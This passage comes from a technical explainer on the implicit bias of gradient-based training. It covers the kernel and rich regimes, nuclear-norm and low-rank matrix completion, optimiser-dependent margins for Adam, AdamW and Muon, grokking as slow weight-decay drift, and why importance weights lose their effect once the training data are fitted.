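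Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, work out which exact fit gradient descent reaches in this model without any penalty. Every u and v starts at α, so every coefficient starts at zero, and the steps are infinitely small. The derivation for w = u² − v² is short:

1. The gradient with respect to u is 2u times the gradient with respect to w, and for v it is −2v times the same quantity. Each weight therefore grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size.
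2. It follows that uᵢ = αe^(sᵢ) and vᵢ = αe^(−sᵢ), where sᵢ accumulates the residuals multiplied by the i-th coordinate of the inputs.
3. Subtracting the squares gives wᵢ = 2α² sinh(2sᵢ), where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2.
4. The vector s is a weighted sum of the training inputs. In the example it is a multiple of (1, 2), so w₁ = 2α² sinh(ν) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(2ν) for some number ν. The condition w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 determines ν.

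Solving for ν gives these end points:

| Starting size α | Fitted coefficients | ℓ1 norm | Growth of u₂ during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 | × 1.005 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 | × 1.56 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.58 | × 15.6 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.51 | × 158 |

Large starting weights lead to the minimum Euclidean norm and small ones to the minimum ℓ1 norm. For any α, the end point is the exact fit that minimises the sum of α²q(wᵢ/α²), where

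q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

This function is close to z²/4 when z is small and grows like |z| log|z| when z is large, which explains the two limits.

The last column of the table shows why the starting size matters. With α = 10, u₂ changes by only half a percent. Over such a small change the model is almost linear in u and v, so training acts like ordinary linear regression. With α = 0.01, the weights have to grow a lot, and a weight that grows at twice the rate ends up much larger. In this case, u₂ grows 158-fold while u₁ grows only 13-fold.

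The same distinction applies to neural networks. The derivatives of a network's output with respect to its weights act as features. In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, these features barely change, so training is minimum-norm regression on the network's initial features. In the rich regime, the features change to suit the data, and the resulting bias need not correspond to any fixed set of features.

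### How small is small?

Woodworth and colleagues prove that a moderately large α is enough to come close to the minimum Euclidean norm, but that α may have to be exponentially small to come close to the minimum ℓ1 norm. An extremely small α is needed when two features are almost equally useful. In the example, α = 0.006 brings w₁ below 0.01. If the input is (1.8, 2) instead, the minimum ℓ1 solution is still (0, 2.5), but α = 0.01 leads to about (0.70, 1.87), and bringing w₁ below 0.01 takes a starting size of about 10⁻¹². Training from such a small start is also slow, because the gradient shrinks to zero as the weights do. With D = 3 or more, the starting weights need to be only polynomially small.

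Depth also makes the implicit bias differ from weight decay. Under squared loss, small starting weights lead to the minimum ℓ1 norm at every depth D, while weight decay penalises |w|^(2/D). Even at D = 2 the two differ for intermediate α, because training doesn't generally end at the exact fit whose u and v are closest to their starting values.

The relative sizes of the starting weights also affect the solution, but only when those weights are large. If the weights of the first coefficient start twice as large as those of the second, large starting weights lead to (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2), while small ones still lead to (0, 2.5).

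Which regime predicts better depends on the true coefficients and the label noise. If only r of the d true coefficients are non-zero and there is little label noise, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples, while the Euclidean solution needs on the order of d. With noisier labels, the exact ℓ1 fit has the weakness described earlier, because it concentrates the noise on a few coefficients.

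Woodworth and colleagues also varied the starting size of the weights in ordinary networks. A network with 5,000 hidden units fitted every MNIST training label at every starting size they tried. Its test error was about 1.4% when they multiplied the standard starting weights by 2 or less, and about 2.4% when they multiplied them by 50 or more. Training only the output layer on top of random hidden units gave a test error of 2.7%. These networks used cross-entropy loss, so the formula for squared loss does not apply to them. Still, the result shows that the starting size alone can change the test error of a network that fits its training labels exactly.

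Weight decay can shift a model from one regime to the other. Without it, the product uv stays at α² throughout training. Weight decay shrinks this product, as if training had started from a smaller α. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) proves for a broad class of such models that the effect lasts after weight decay is switched off.

### Matrices: small nuclear norm or low rank

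A two-layer linear network computes a matrix product M = UVᵀ. For a given M, half the sum of all squared entries of U and V is at least the nuclear norm of M (the sum of its singular values), with equality for a suitable choice of U and V. Weight decay on the two layers therefore penalises the nuclear norm of M, as in the ℓ1 result but with singular values in place of coefficients.

The choice of norm can change the value that fills a missing matrix entry. Suppose a 2-by-2 matrix is missing its top-left entry, x, and the other three entries are 1. Minimising the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm of the entries, gives x = 0. Minimising the nuclear norm gives x = 1, which makes the two rows equal and the rank 1.

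Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that unpenalised gradient descent from small weights also finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, and experiments often support this. Woodworth and colleagues hid 40 of the 100 entries of a rank-one matrix and trained U and V, each with k columns, from random entries of variance α². The nuclear norm ended close to that of the true matrix when α²k was well below 1, but the missing entries barely moved from their starting values when it was well above 1. A wider model therefore needs smaller starting weights to stay in the rich regime.

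However, the conjecture is false in general. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, change the known bottom-right entry from 1 to 0 and leave the other two known entries at 1. The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at x = 0. Training can do the opposite and send x to infinity, for a simple reason:

1. With infinitely small steps and suitably balanced layers, the determinant of the product matrix never changes sign. In half of all random starts it is positive.
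2. A positive determinant means that x times the bottom-right entry exceeds the product of the two off-diagonal entries.
3. As training fits the data, the off-diagonal product tends to 1 and the bottom-right entry tends to 0, so x must grow without limit.

For instance, when the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, x is about 100 or more. Every norm of the matrix then grows as the loss falls, while the matrix gets closer to having rank 1. This holds for networks with two or more layers.

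With less special labels, x need not go to infinity, but training can still miss the smallest nuclear norm. If the bottom-right entry is 0.1, the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.1, whereas training from a positive determinant ends with x at 10 or more, and the matrix has rank 1 at x = 10. Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank describes the implicit bias better than a small norm. When all three known entries are 1, both descriptions give x = 1, so experiments on such matrices can't distinguish between them.

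### ReLU networks: total curvature

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, derive the penalty that weight decay places on the function computed by a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and as many units as needed. Each hidden unit adds a·max(wx + b, 0) to the output, and weight decay acts on a and w but not on the bias b.

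A hidden unit puts one bend in the graph of the function, where the slope changes by |aw|. Multiplying w and b by a positive constant and dividing a by the same constant leaves the function unchanged, so we can choose the constant that makes (a² + w²)/2 smallest. This minimum is |aw|, the size of the bend. Summing over the units gives the total change of slope, or in calculus terms

∫ |f″(x)| dx.

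In the full theorem, the penalty is the larger of this integral and the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right.

In the six-point example from the beginning, the straight segments joining the points have slopes 1, 3.5, −1.5, 1 and 1. The absolute changes in slope add up to 10, the minimum for an exact fit. The line with narrow spikes has a total above 250, although its excess risk is only 0.009, compared with 0.033 for the segments. A vanishing weight decay therefore rules out the spikes, which would fit the noise with less harm to generalisation, and leads instead to the fit with tempered overfitting.

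On other data, several functions can share the smallest total, because a gradual bend adds as much to it as a sharp one. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points with a tiny weight decay. Both networks reached the minimum penalty but computed visibly different functions. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to several inputs, where the penalty is a more complicated measure based on higher derivatives.

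The evidence for unpenalised training of these networks is experimental. Woodworth and colleagues trained a network with one input and 10,000 hidden units. It learned nearly straight segments between the data points when the starting weights were small, as weight decay would favour, and smooth curves when they were large. The shape of those curves depended on the relative sizes of the two layers.

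### Changing the optimiser instead

The optimiser can have the same effect as a change of parametrisation. Mirror descent keeps the weights w but applies each gradient step to ∇R(w), where R is a convex function. In linear regression, if training starts where R is smallest, ∇R(w) remains a weighted sum of the training inputs. An exact fit that meets this condition is the one that minimises R. Choosing R(w) = ‖w‖²/2 gives ordinary gradient descent, and choosing the sum of α²q(wᵢ/α²) gives the same path as training u and v.

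At each step, steepest descent in a given norm chooses the update that lowers the loss fastest among those of a fixed size in that norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute weight, this update moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. In the regression example, this sign descent starts from zero and moves along (1, 1) to (1.67, 1.67), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm. With several training examples, sign descent on squared loss is not guaranteed to find the exact fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, because the signs can change along the way.

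The link between optimiser and norm is firmer in classification. On separable data, steepest descent with respect to a norm tends to maximise the margin relative to that norm. In the earlier example with two positive examples at (1, 0) and (0, 2), gradient descent slowly approaches the direction (1, 0.5), while sign descent started from zero stays on the direction (1, 1). These two directions give opposite labels to a new input at (1, −1.8).

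### Adam and AdamW

Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size, so it behaves much like sign descent when the gradients are steady. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that Adam reaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin in logistic regression on separable data.

They then compare the optimisers on a two-layer ReLU network. The first input coordinate roughly separates the two classes, and the second carries additional information. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only the first coordinate. Sign descent moves equally far along both, even if the gradient for the second is small, and learns a bent boundary closer to the best possible one. They prove that, under certain conditions on the clusters, such a bent boundary has a lower test error. The proofs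 assume unlimited data and a simplified loss, so they concern which features a network learns rather than which exact fit it selects. In experiments on six benchmarks with misleading features, Adam did better than SGD.

AdamW applies weight decay by multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay coefficient, instead of adding a penalty term to the gradient that Adam rescales. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges when it uses all the training data at each step, the end point satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss without a penalty, subject to the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value. The proof requires step sizes that never increase but have an infinite sum, and a restriction on Adam's two averaging rates.

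Sign descent with the same kind of weight decay shows where the limit comes from. The decay shrinks a weight of size 1/λ by η at each step, and the gradient update can increase its size by at most η, so the weight can't grow any further.

Unlike a ridge penalty, such a limit can allow an exact fit to the training data. In the regression example, sign descent adds the same amount to both weights at every step, while weight decay shrinks the difference between them. The difference therefore disappears whatever the starting weights, and with suitably shrinking steps the weights settle at (1.67, 1.67) for every λ up to 0.6. The limit prevents an exact fit only when λ is above 0.6. With λ = 1, training ends at (1, 1) and the model predicts 3 instead of 5.

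Below that threshold, the constraint alone doesn't determine which exact fit AdamW finds. With λ = 0.1, every exact fit whose weights are all below 10 in absolute value minimises the constrained problem, so Xie and Li's theorem is consistent with AdamW converging to any of them.

### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it replaces all the non-zero singular values of the gradient matrix with 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) show in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that, with AdamW's kind of weight decay and a decay coefficient of λ, Muon keeps each weight matrix's spectral norm below 1/λ once it has fallen that low.

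Earlier work had shown that ideal Muon without weight decay maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm in linear classification. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove that the practical version instead ends up maximising the margin relative to the Frobenius norm, as gradient descent does. With diag(2, 1) as the only training matrix, the spectral solution is diag(1/3, 1/3) and the Frobenius solution is diag(0.4, 0.2).

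The cause is a small constant, usually ε = 10⁻⁷, that practical Muon adds to the gradient's size before dividing the gradient by the sum. As the loss goes to zero, the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε, so the division no longer brings it to a standard size. Practical Muon then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. This only multiplies very small values by about 485, so the update becomes an ordinary gradient step with a large step size.

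This theorem has little bearing on real training runs. The polynomial stops working as intended only when the gradient is smaller than about ε/485, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a training loss of similar size for inputs of length 1. Until then, practical Muon should behave much more like the ideal version. For inputs of length 1, the theorem also requires a step size below about 10⁻⁹. The result is still a warning about proofs that leave out small constants, and it may be relevant to Adam, which usually adds a small constant to its denominator too.

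Removing ε doesn't necessarily restore the spectral margin. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu give examples where a fixed number of polynomial steps without ε leads to a direction that maximises neither margin. With a different polynomial, letting the number of steps grow logarithmically during training restores the spectral margin.

### A single neuron that minimises nothing

For some models, no function of the weights describes which exact fit training selects. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, prove this for a single ReLU neuron, which predicts max(w·x, 0). Their three training inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0. For every positive γ, the exact fits are the same, namely (5, −1, s) with s at most 1. Gradient descent from zero with tiny steps reaches different ones:

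| γ | Third weight s at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

Early in training, the neuron's prediction for the third example is positive, which pushes the third weight down. Later the prediction becomes zero, the example no longer affects training, and the third weight stays where it is. If training always minimised some function R of the weights, R would have to take the same minimum value at all three end points, since the set of exact fits is the same each time. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to prove that R must be constant except possibly at zero, so it can't favour one non-zero solution over another.

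The theorem rules out an exact description but not a useful approximation. Even with γ = 5, the weights are less than 0.1% longer than those of the shortest exact fit. Whenever gradient descent from zero reaches an exact fit, the neuron's weights are at most twice as long as the shortest that fit the data exactly. A function R that also depends on the data could describe the choice exactly, but it would explain something only if it were simple, because we can always define R as 0 at the end point of training and 1 everywhere else.

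### Estimating the bias from a training run

For networks too complicated to analyse, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the bias directly. They assume that the trained weights minimise the loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradient of the penalty must cancel the gradient of the loss, so they choose a family of penalties and fit their strengths by regression. A second version uses the whole training path and compares the actual updates with the loss gradient.

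In tests where the penalty was already known, the method recovered moderate ℓ1 and squared penalties in deep ReLU networks. In a linear regression with ten weights, it also recovered the penalty that Ali and colleagues derived for early stopping. That penalty is defined by a symmetric matrix with 55 unknown entries, and one trained model supplies only ten equations, so the test combined models trained on ten different datasets.

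The results for dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, were less clear. A squared penalty on the weights explained only a small part of the loss gradient. Networks retrained with the fitted penalty in place of dropout did not match the test performance of those trained with dropout.

The method also can't detect the bias that comes from starting gradient descent at zero. In the regression example, that starting point leads to the exact fit (1, 2), where the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is zero too. The path gives no more information, because Rudoler and colleagues measure departures from the loss gradient and every update followed it exactly.

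## What a small weight decay does after the data are fitted

People usually train networks with some weight decay, so implicit bias and an explicit penalty both affect the same run. If the decay is small, training first fits the data almost as it would without a penalty and comes close to an exact fit that depends on the starting weights. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights towards a fit with a smaller norm.

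### Two speeds in one example

We return to the single training example with input (1, 2) and label 5, and train from weights (3, 0) with very small steps. The objective is half the squared residual plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 0.05. The starting weights are the sum of 0.6·(1, 2) and a surplus of (2.4, −1.2) that does not affect the training prediction.

The two parts change independently. The multiple of (1, 2) approaches 5/5.05 = 0.99 at a rate of 5.05, so its distance from that value halves every 0.14 time units. The data do not affect the surplus, so only weight decay shrinks it, at a rate of 0.05, which halves it every 14 time units.

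| Training time | Weights | Prediction at (1, 2) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | (3.27, 0.83) | 4.94 | 3.27 |
| 14 | (2.18, 1.38) | 4.95 | 2.18 |
| 60 | (1.11, 1.92) | 4.95 | 1.11 |
| 200 | (0.99, 1.98) | 4.95 | 0.99 |

After time 1, the training prediction hardly moves, while the prediction for the new input (1, 0) falls by 70%.

The surplus at time t is e^(−λt)·(2.4, −1.2), so it depends only on the product λt. If λ goes to zero at a fixed time, the surplus stays at (2.4, −1.2), and longer training then leads to (3.4, 0.8). If time goes to infinity at a fixed λ, the surplus disappears, and letting λ go to zero afterwards leads to (1, 2). The result of training with vanishing weight decay therefore depends on how the training time compares with 1/λ. For gradient descent with step size η, a time of 1/λ corresponds to 1/(ηλ) steps.

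### Drift along the exact fits

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that the same thing happens for a broad class of losses. As λ goes to zero:

1. Over any fixed period, the path with weight decay converges to the path without it, which leads to an exact fit if training succeeds.
2. If we measure time in units of 1/λ, the path converges to a curve that starts at that exact fit and stays within the set of exact fits. At every point, it moves in whichever direction within the set lowers the norm fastest.

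*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives a geometric reason. Close to the set of exact fits, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and part of this pull is perpendicular to the set. The loss gradient cancels that part, which leaves the fit with a residual of order λ (0.05 in the example). Nothing opposes the part that runs along the set.

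Boursier and colleagues assume that:

- The loss has three continuous derivatives and belongs to a well-behaved class that includes polynomials, exponentials and their combinations.
- The path without weight decay stays bounded.
- It ends on a smooth surface of minima, and the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction that leads off this surface.

Under these assumptions, the final weights for small λ lie close to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the norm among exact fits. In linear regression, the set of exact fits is flat, and only the minimum-norm solution satisfies these conditions. If the set is curved, the drift may stop at a local minimum of the norm.

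The second assumption fails for classification when the classes are separable. Without a penalty, the weights grow without limit, so there is no set of finite weights minimising the loss for weight decay to move along.

The third assumption can fail at sparse solutions, where the result would be most interesting. When a model's coefficients are written as w = u² − v², which favours a small ℓ1 norm, the surface of minima can have singular points where many weights are zero. The theorem describes the drift towards these points but not what happens on reaching them, which Boursier and colleagues leave open. Musat proves that, for smooth networks, the surface has no singular points for almost every set of labels, but noiseless labels from a sparse rule are among the exceptions.

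### Why a smaller norm may not help

The theorem covers only the weights, not test error, which the drift can lower or raise. Suppose the features in the two-weight example are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. If the true weights are (1, 2), the drift lowers the excess risk from 7.2 to almost zero. If they are (3.4, 0.8), the same drift raises it from almost zero to 7.2.

Musat's smallest demonstration depends on the task in the same way. A linear model with two weights, starting at (−1, 1), trains on the single sum 1 + 1 = 2. The weights first reach about (0, 2), then drift to (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. The model fits the example in about ten steps and generalises after a few hundred. But the rule "double the second number" also fits the example, and if that were the task, the drift would take the weights from a correct solution to a wrong one.

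Removing a surplus in a random direction helps on average. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez et al., 2026) shows that, with equal-variance Gaussian features, such a surplus adds its squared length to the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution. The drift from weight decay can remove this added risk, but not the error from missing signal and fitted noise.

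The norm of the weights can also fall without changing any prediction. Suppose a network with weights u and v predicts uvx, and its only training example is x = 1 with label 1. Every pair with uv = 1 fits this example exactly. Starting from (4, 0.25), a small weight decay moves the weights to about (1, 1). The squared norm falls from 16.06 to about 2, while the network computes practically the same function throughout.

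### Grokking as slow drift

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in networks learning modular arithmetic. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), Lyu, Jin and colleagues reproduced it with a two-layer ReLU network of 1,024 hidden units. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, and the network trained on 40% of all pairs. After a million steps, it had fitted every training pair, but its test accuracy was still close to chance. By about ten million steps, its test accuracy had jumped to 100%.

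The step size η was 0.002 and the weight decay λ was 0.0001, so 1/(ηλ) is five million steps, which is consistent with a slow drift. Larger starting weights delayed the jump, and stronger decay made it happen earlier, until the decay was so strong that training accuracy collapsed.

Boursier and colleagues ran three regression experiments in which the training labels had no noise:

| Model | λ | Training loss near zero by time | Much lower test loss by about |
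|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix completion | 0.001 | 1 | 10,000 |
| ReLU network with one input | 0.001 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Diagonal linear network | 0.0001 | 100 | 100,000 |

The first experiment used a product of two 20-by-10 matrices to recover a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries. All the singular values of the product were large soon after the fit. From about time 100, all but three fell towards zero, and the remaining three approached the true values.

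The ReLU network had 100 hidden units and trained on ten points from a sum of three ReLU functions. Its late solution had far fewer bends than its early one. The diagonal network had to find 61 coefficients, only three of them non-zero, from 12 points, and the drift led it to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. In both cases the true function suited the norm that weight decay reduces, so these experiments show how the drift works but not how often it helps. The theorem also doesn't cover the ReLU network, because ReLU isn't smooth.

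Musat tested the direction of the drift by training five networks with 128 hidden units on addition modulo 11, with a weight decay of 0.0001. The updates most closely matched the norm-reducing direction along the set of exact fits while the test loss was falling. Only seven pairs were held out for testing, so this is better evidence about the path of the weights than about generalisation.

His second test removed the fitting stage. At every step, the simulation set the output layer of a network with 512 hidden units to the weights with the smallest norm that fitted all the training pairs, so the training loss was always zero. It then adjusted the first layer to reduce the sum of the two layers' squared norms, which required features that let small output weights produce the labels. For addition modulo 37, test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. Reducing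 the norm was thus enough to produce both the delay and the useful features in this network.

### How long the delay lasts

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that all three stages occur in order for ridge regression with noiseless labels: an early fit to the training data, a long period of high test error and finally low test error. Their standard experiment uses 100 examples, each with 1,000 Gaussian features of variance 0.001. The starting weights have variance 1, the step size is 1 and λ is 0.0001.

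For these values, their bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, but the test error stays above 0.01 for about 12,000. Cutting λ to a tenth makes this second period ten times longer. Raising the variance of the starting weights a hundredfold only triples it, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the weights' starting size.

However, this late improvement involves very little learning. The true weights have length 1, so predicting zero everywhere would give a test error of 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01. The test error falls mainly because weight decay erases the random starting weights. The theorem also allows features of unequal variance, and in that case the final model can do much better than predicting zero.

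The same logarithm appears in a theorem by Lyu and colleagues about smooth homogeneous networks whose starting weights have a large scale α and whose initial output is zero. Weight decay shrinks the overall size of the weights roughly as αe^(−λt), and the network stays in the kernel regime while this size is large. A sharp transition occurs around time log(α)/λ, when the size reaches 1. Slightly later, the weights nearly satisfy the first-order conditions for the smallest norm or, in classification, the largest margin.

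This result covers separable classification, which Boursier and colleagues exclude, but it requires α to grow without limit while λ shrinks at a rate tied to α. Boursier and colleagues point out that it also does not establish what happens to the weights after the transition.

Lyu and colleagues then built two classification tasks on which the transition has opposite effects. On both, they trained a diagonal linear network, which moves from the solution with the largest Euclidean margin to the one with the largest ℓ1 margin. In one task, only three of 100,000 input features mattered. With 256 examples, test accuracy was poor at first and rose to 100% after the transition. In the other, 32 training points came from two groups with a wide Euclidean gap between them, and the true weights were not sparse. Test accuracy reached 100% early and then fell to nearly 50%. They call this second case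 "misgrokking".

### Whether grokking needs weight decay

When Lyu and colleagues trained a network on modular addition without weight decay, it still generalised perfectly in the end, but its test accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping. Boursier and colleagues summarise the finding as a much later and less sharp transition.

One likely reason is that unpenalised training approaches the largest margin only logarithmically, whereas weight decay removes surplus weights exponentially fast. Rounding errors may also prevent grokking. Xu and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues (2025), who attribute the absence of grokking in unregularised networks to numerical instability in the softmax function.

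In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. They demonstrate grokking in a polynomial regression problem and attribute it to features that begin to change late in training. In their account, a large starting norm matters because it makes the network almost linear in its weights. Weight decay can amplify grokking, perhaps by forcing the features to change.

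Boursier and colleagues take the opposite view for regression, where they know of no way for grokking to occur without weight decay. The disagreement is partly about what counts as fitted. With squared loss and no penalty, training stops at an exact fit, so no improvement can follow. A late improvement like the one Kumar and colleagues describe must happen while small residuals remain, even though the training loss can look like zero on a plot.

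The evidence therefore favours Kumar and colleagues on the general question, since a model can generalise without weight decay long after its training error has become small. But in regression, moving from one exact fit to a better one requires some additional influence, and weight decay is the best understood.

### Weight decay that still matters after it stops

So far λ has stayed constant. Jacobs and colleagues vary it during training and find that past weight decay can affect which solution training later reaches among those that fit the data exactly.

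The model w = u² − v² makes this easy to calculate. If every u and v starts at 1 and there is no decay, the two-weight example ends at (0.92, 2.04). Applying weight decay of 0.05 to u and v for 46 time units reduces the products uv from 1 to 0.01, as if every u and v had started at 0.1. After the decay is switched off, training continues to (0.16, 2.42), the exact fit reached from that smaller start. The fit depends only on the decay's strength multiplied by its duration, so a decay of 0.5 for 4.6 time units would lead to the same fit.

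Jacobs and colleagues distinguish three effects of this kind:

- **Type of bias.** The norm that later training favours changes, here from nearly Euclidean towards ℓ1. For products of matrices, it changes from the Frobenius norm towards the nuclear norm.
- **Positional bias.** Without a penalty, later training favours solutions near the starting coefficients. Weight decay moves this favoured point towards zero. If u starts at 2 and v at 1, the point moves from 3 to 0.03 during the 46 time units above.
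- **Range shrinking.** In some deeper parametrisations, the penalty narrows the range of solutions that training can still reach, which can put good ones out of reach.

A direct penalty on the coefficients of a linear model does not change the geometry in this way. It can still have a lasting effect by moving the weights, since any surplus in them that ridge regression has removed does not return when the penalty stops. But once an ℓ1 penalty stops, ordinary gradient descent moves from the current weights to the nearest exact fit in Euclidean distance and no longer favours sparse solutions.

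Jacobs and colleagues used 5,000 training steps to recover a low-rank matrix from linear measurements. They compared no weight decay, constant decay of 0.01 or 0.02, and decay of 0.02 that stopped after 2,500 steps. Every run reached a training error below 0.01, but only the run that stopped decay early also brought the reconstruction error below 0.01. Constant decay of 0.01 applied the same total decay as that run, so the timing made the difference. Weight decay prevents the matrix from fitting the measurements exactly while it is on. Turning it off removes the resulting error but keeps the bias towards a small nuclear norm.

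A test with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, five of them truly non-zero, illustrates range shrinking. When each coefficient was the product of two weights, training recovered the true values after strong decay had ended. With three weights, moderate decay helped, but the strongest decay left the first coefficient at 1.58 instead of 1.

They also fine-tuned a small vision transformer on images and GPT-2 on Shakespeare's text. For GPT-2, they trained only a low-rank product of two matrices added to the original weights.

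| Task and initial decay | Kept on | Switched off partway | Half as strong, kept on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, 0.2 | 71.08% | 73.66% | 71.76% |
| ImageNet accuracy, 0.02 | 74.58% | 75.24% | 75.05% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, 0.2 | 52.38% | 56.70% | 54.95% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, 0.02 | 57.05% | 57.78% | 57.33% |
| GPT-2 validation loss, 1.0 | 3.44 | 3.42 | 3.43 |
| GPT-2 validation loss, 0.2 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.42 |

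Switching off weight decay helped in every row, but the large gains appear where constant decay was strong enough to do harm. At the weaker settings, the advantage over using half the decay is less than half a percentage point, and Jacobs and colleagues give no measure of random variation for the ImageNet results. The transformers also don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Much of the improvement could come from removing an excessive penalty, without any lasting change in geometry.

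### When the penalty overrides the starting point

Weight decay and implicit bias favour similar solutions if training would favour small weights anyway. In linear regression from zero weights, training already finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so weight decay has no excess to remove. In separable linear classification, both lead towards the maximum margin. For the model w = u² − v² with a very small start, both favour a small ℓ1 norm.

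When the starting weights are large, the penalty eventually overrides their effect on which exact fit is reached. Xu and colleagues describe this as replacing a badly chosen prior with a suitable one. That description fits random starting weights, which contain no information about the task. In fine-tuning, however, the starting weights come from earlier training and may be worth keeping. Penalising the squared distance from the starting weights avoids this conflict. In linear regression, as the strength of this penalty approaches zero, the solution approaches the exact fit that unpenalised gradient descent reaches from the same starting weights.

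Weight decay also takes time to override the fit that the starting weights selected. With a step size η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 0.0001, the time scale 1/(ηλ) is ten million steps, so a much shorter run ends close to that fit. Muscarnera and colleagues propose speeding up the drift with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one. If the loss is approximately quadratic near the exact fit, setting β = 1 − 2√(ηλ) shrinks the surplus as fast as possible without oscillation. The time scale then falls to about 1/√(ηλ), or about 3,200 steps here.

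## Training-set penalties that lose their effect once every example is fitted

Weight decay keeps changing a network after it fits the training data exactly, because exact fits differ in weight norm. Several other common penalties depend on the weights only through the model's losses or predictions on the training examples. In regression, all exact fits make the same predictions at the training inputs, so such a penalty has the same value for all of them and can't favour one over another.

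People mostly use these additions to make a model work well for particular groups of examples rather than just on average:

- Importance weights multiply the loss of some examples, such as those from a rare class.
- Worst-group training minimises the largest of several groups' average losses.
- Fairness and invariance penalties add a cost when the model treats groups or data sources differently, for instance when it makes more errors on one group than on another.

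Suppose a model has zero training loss on every group. The gap between the groups' training error rates is then zero. Losses can't be negative, so the model also minimises the average loss, the largest group loss and every weighted sum of the group losses. Changing the importance weights therefore doesn't change which models are optimal, although it may change which of them training reaches.

When linear regression can fit every training example exactly, importance weights don't change the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero. They rescale the residuals in each update, but every update is still a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so gradient descent ends at the same minimum-norm solution. With a ridge penalty, the weights do affect the solution, because the penalty prevents an exact fit and the weights influence how much error remains on each example. If the training inputs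 are perpendicular and have length 1, adding a ridge penalty with coefficient 0.1 to the weighted sum of squared residuals leaves 9% of a label unfitted when its importance weight is 1, but only 0.1% when it is 100.

### Importance weights fade as scores grow

With the logistic loss, training never reaches zero loss, so importance weights keep some effect at any finite time. We can calculate how much in the earlier case with two positive examples at (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their signed scores are w₁ and 2w₂, and without a penalty the model's weights tend to the maximum-margin direction (1, 0.5).

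Suppose the example at (0, 2) now has an importance weight of 100. Its score m at training time t satisfies m + e^m = 1 + 400t instead of 1 + 4t. For large t, m is about log(400t), which exceeds its previous value by log 100, or 4.6. The other score is unchanged. Both scores keep growing like log t, so a fixed lead of 4.6 matters less and less for the direction of the weights:

| Training time | w₂/w₁, equal importance | w₂/w₁, importance of 100 at (0, 2) |
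|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 10⁶ | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10¹² | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The effect disappears extremely slowly here. The predicted label of the new input at (1, −1.8) changes at a time of about 3 × 10²³, compared with about 260,000 with equal importance.

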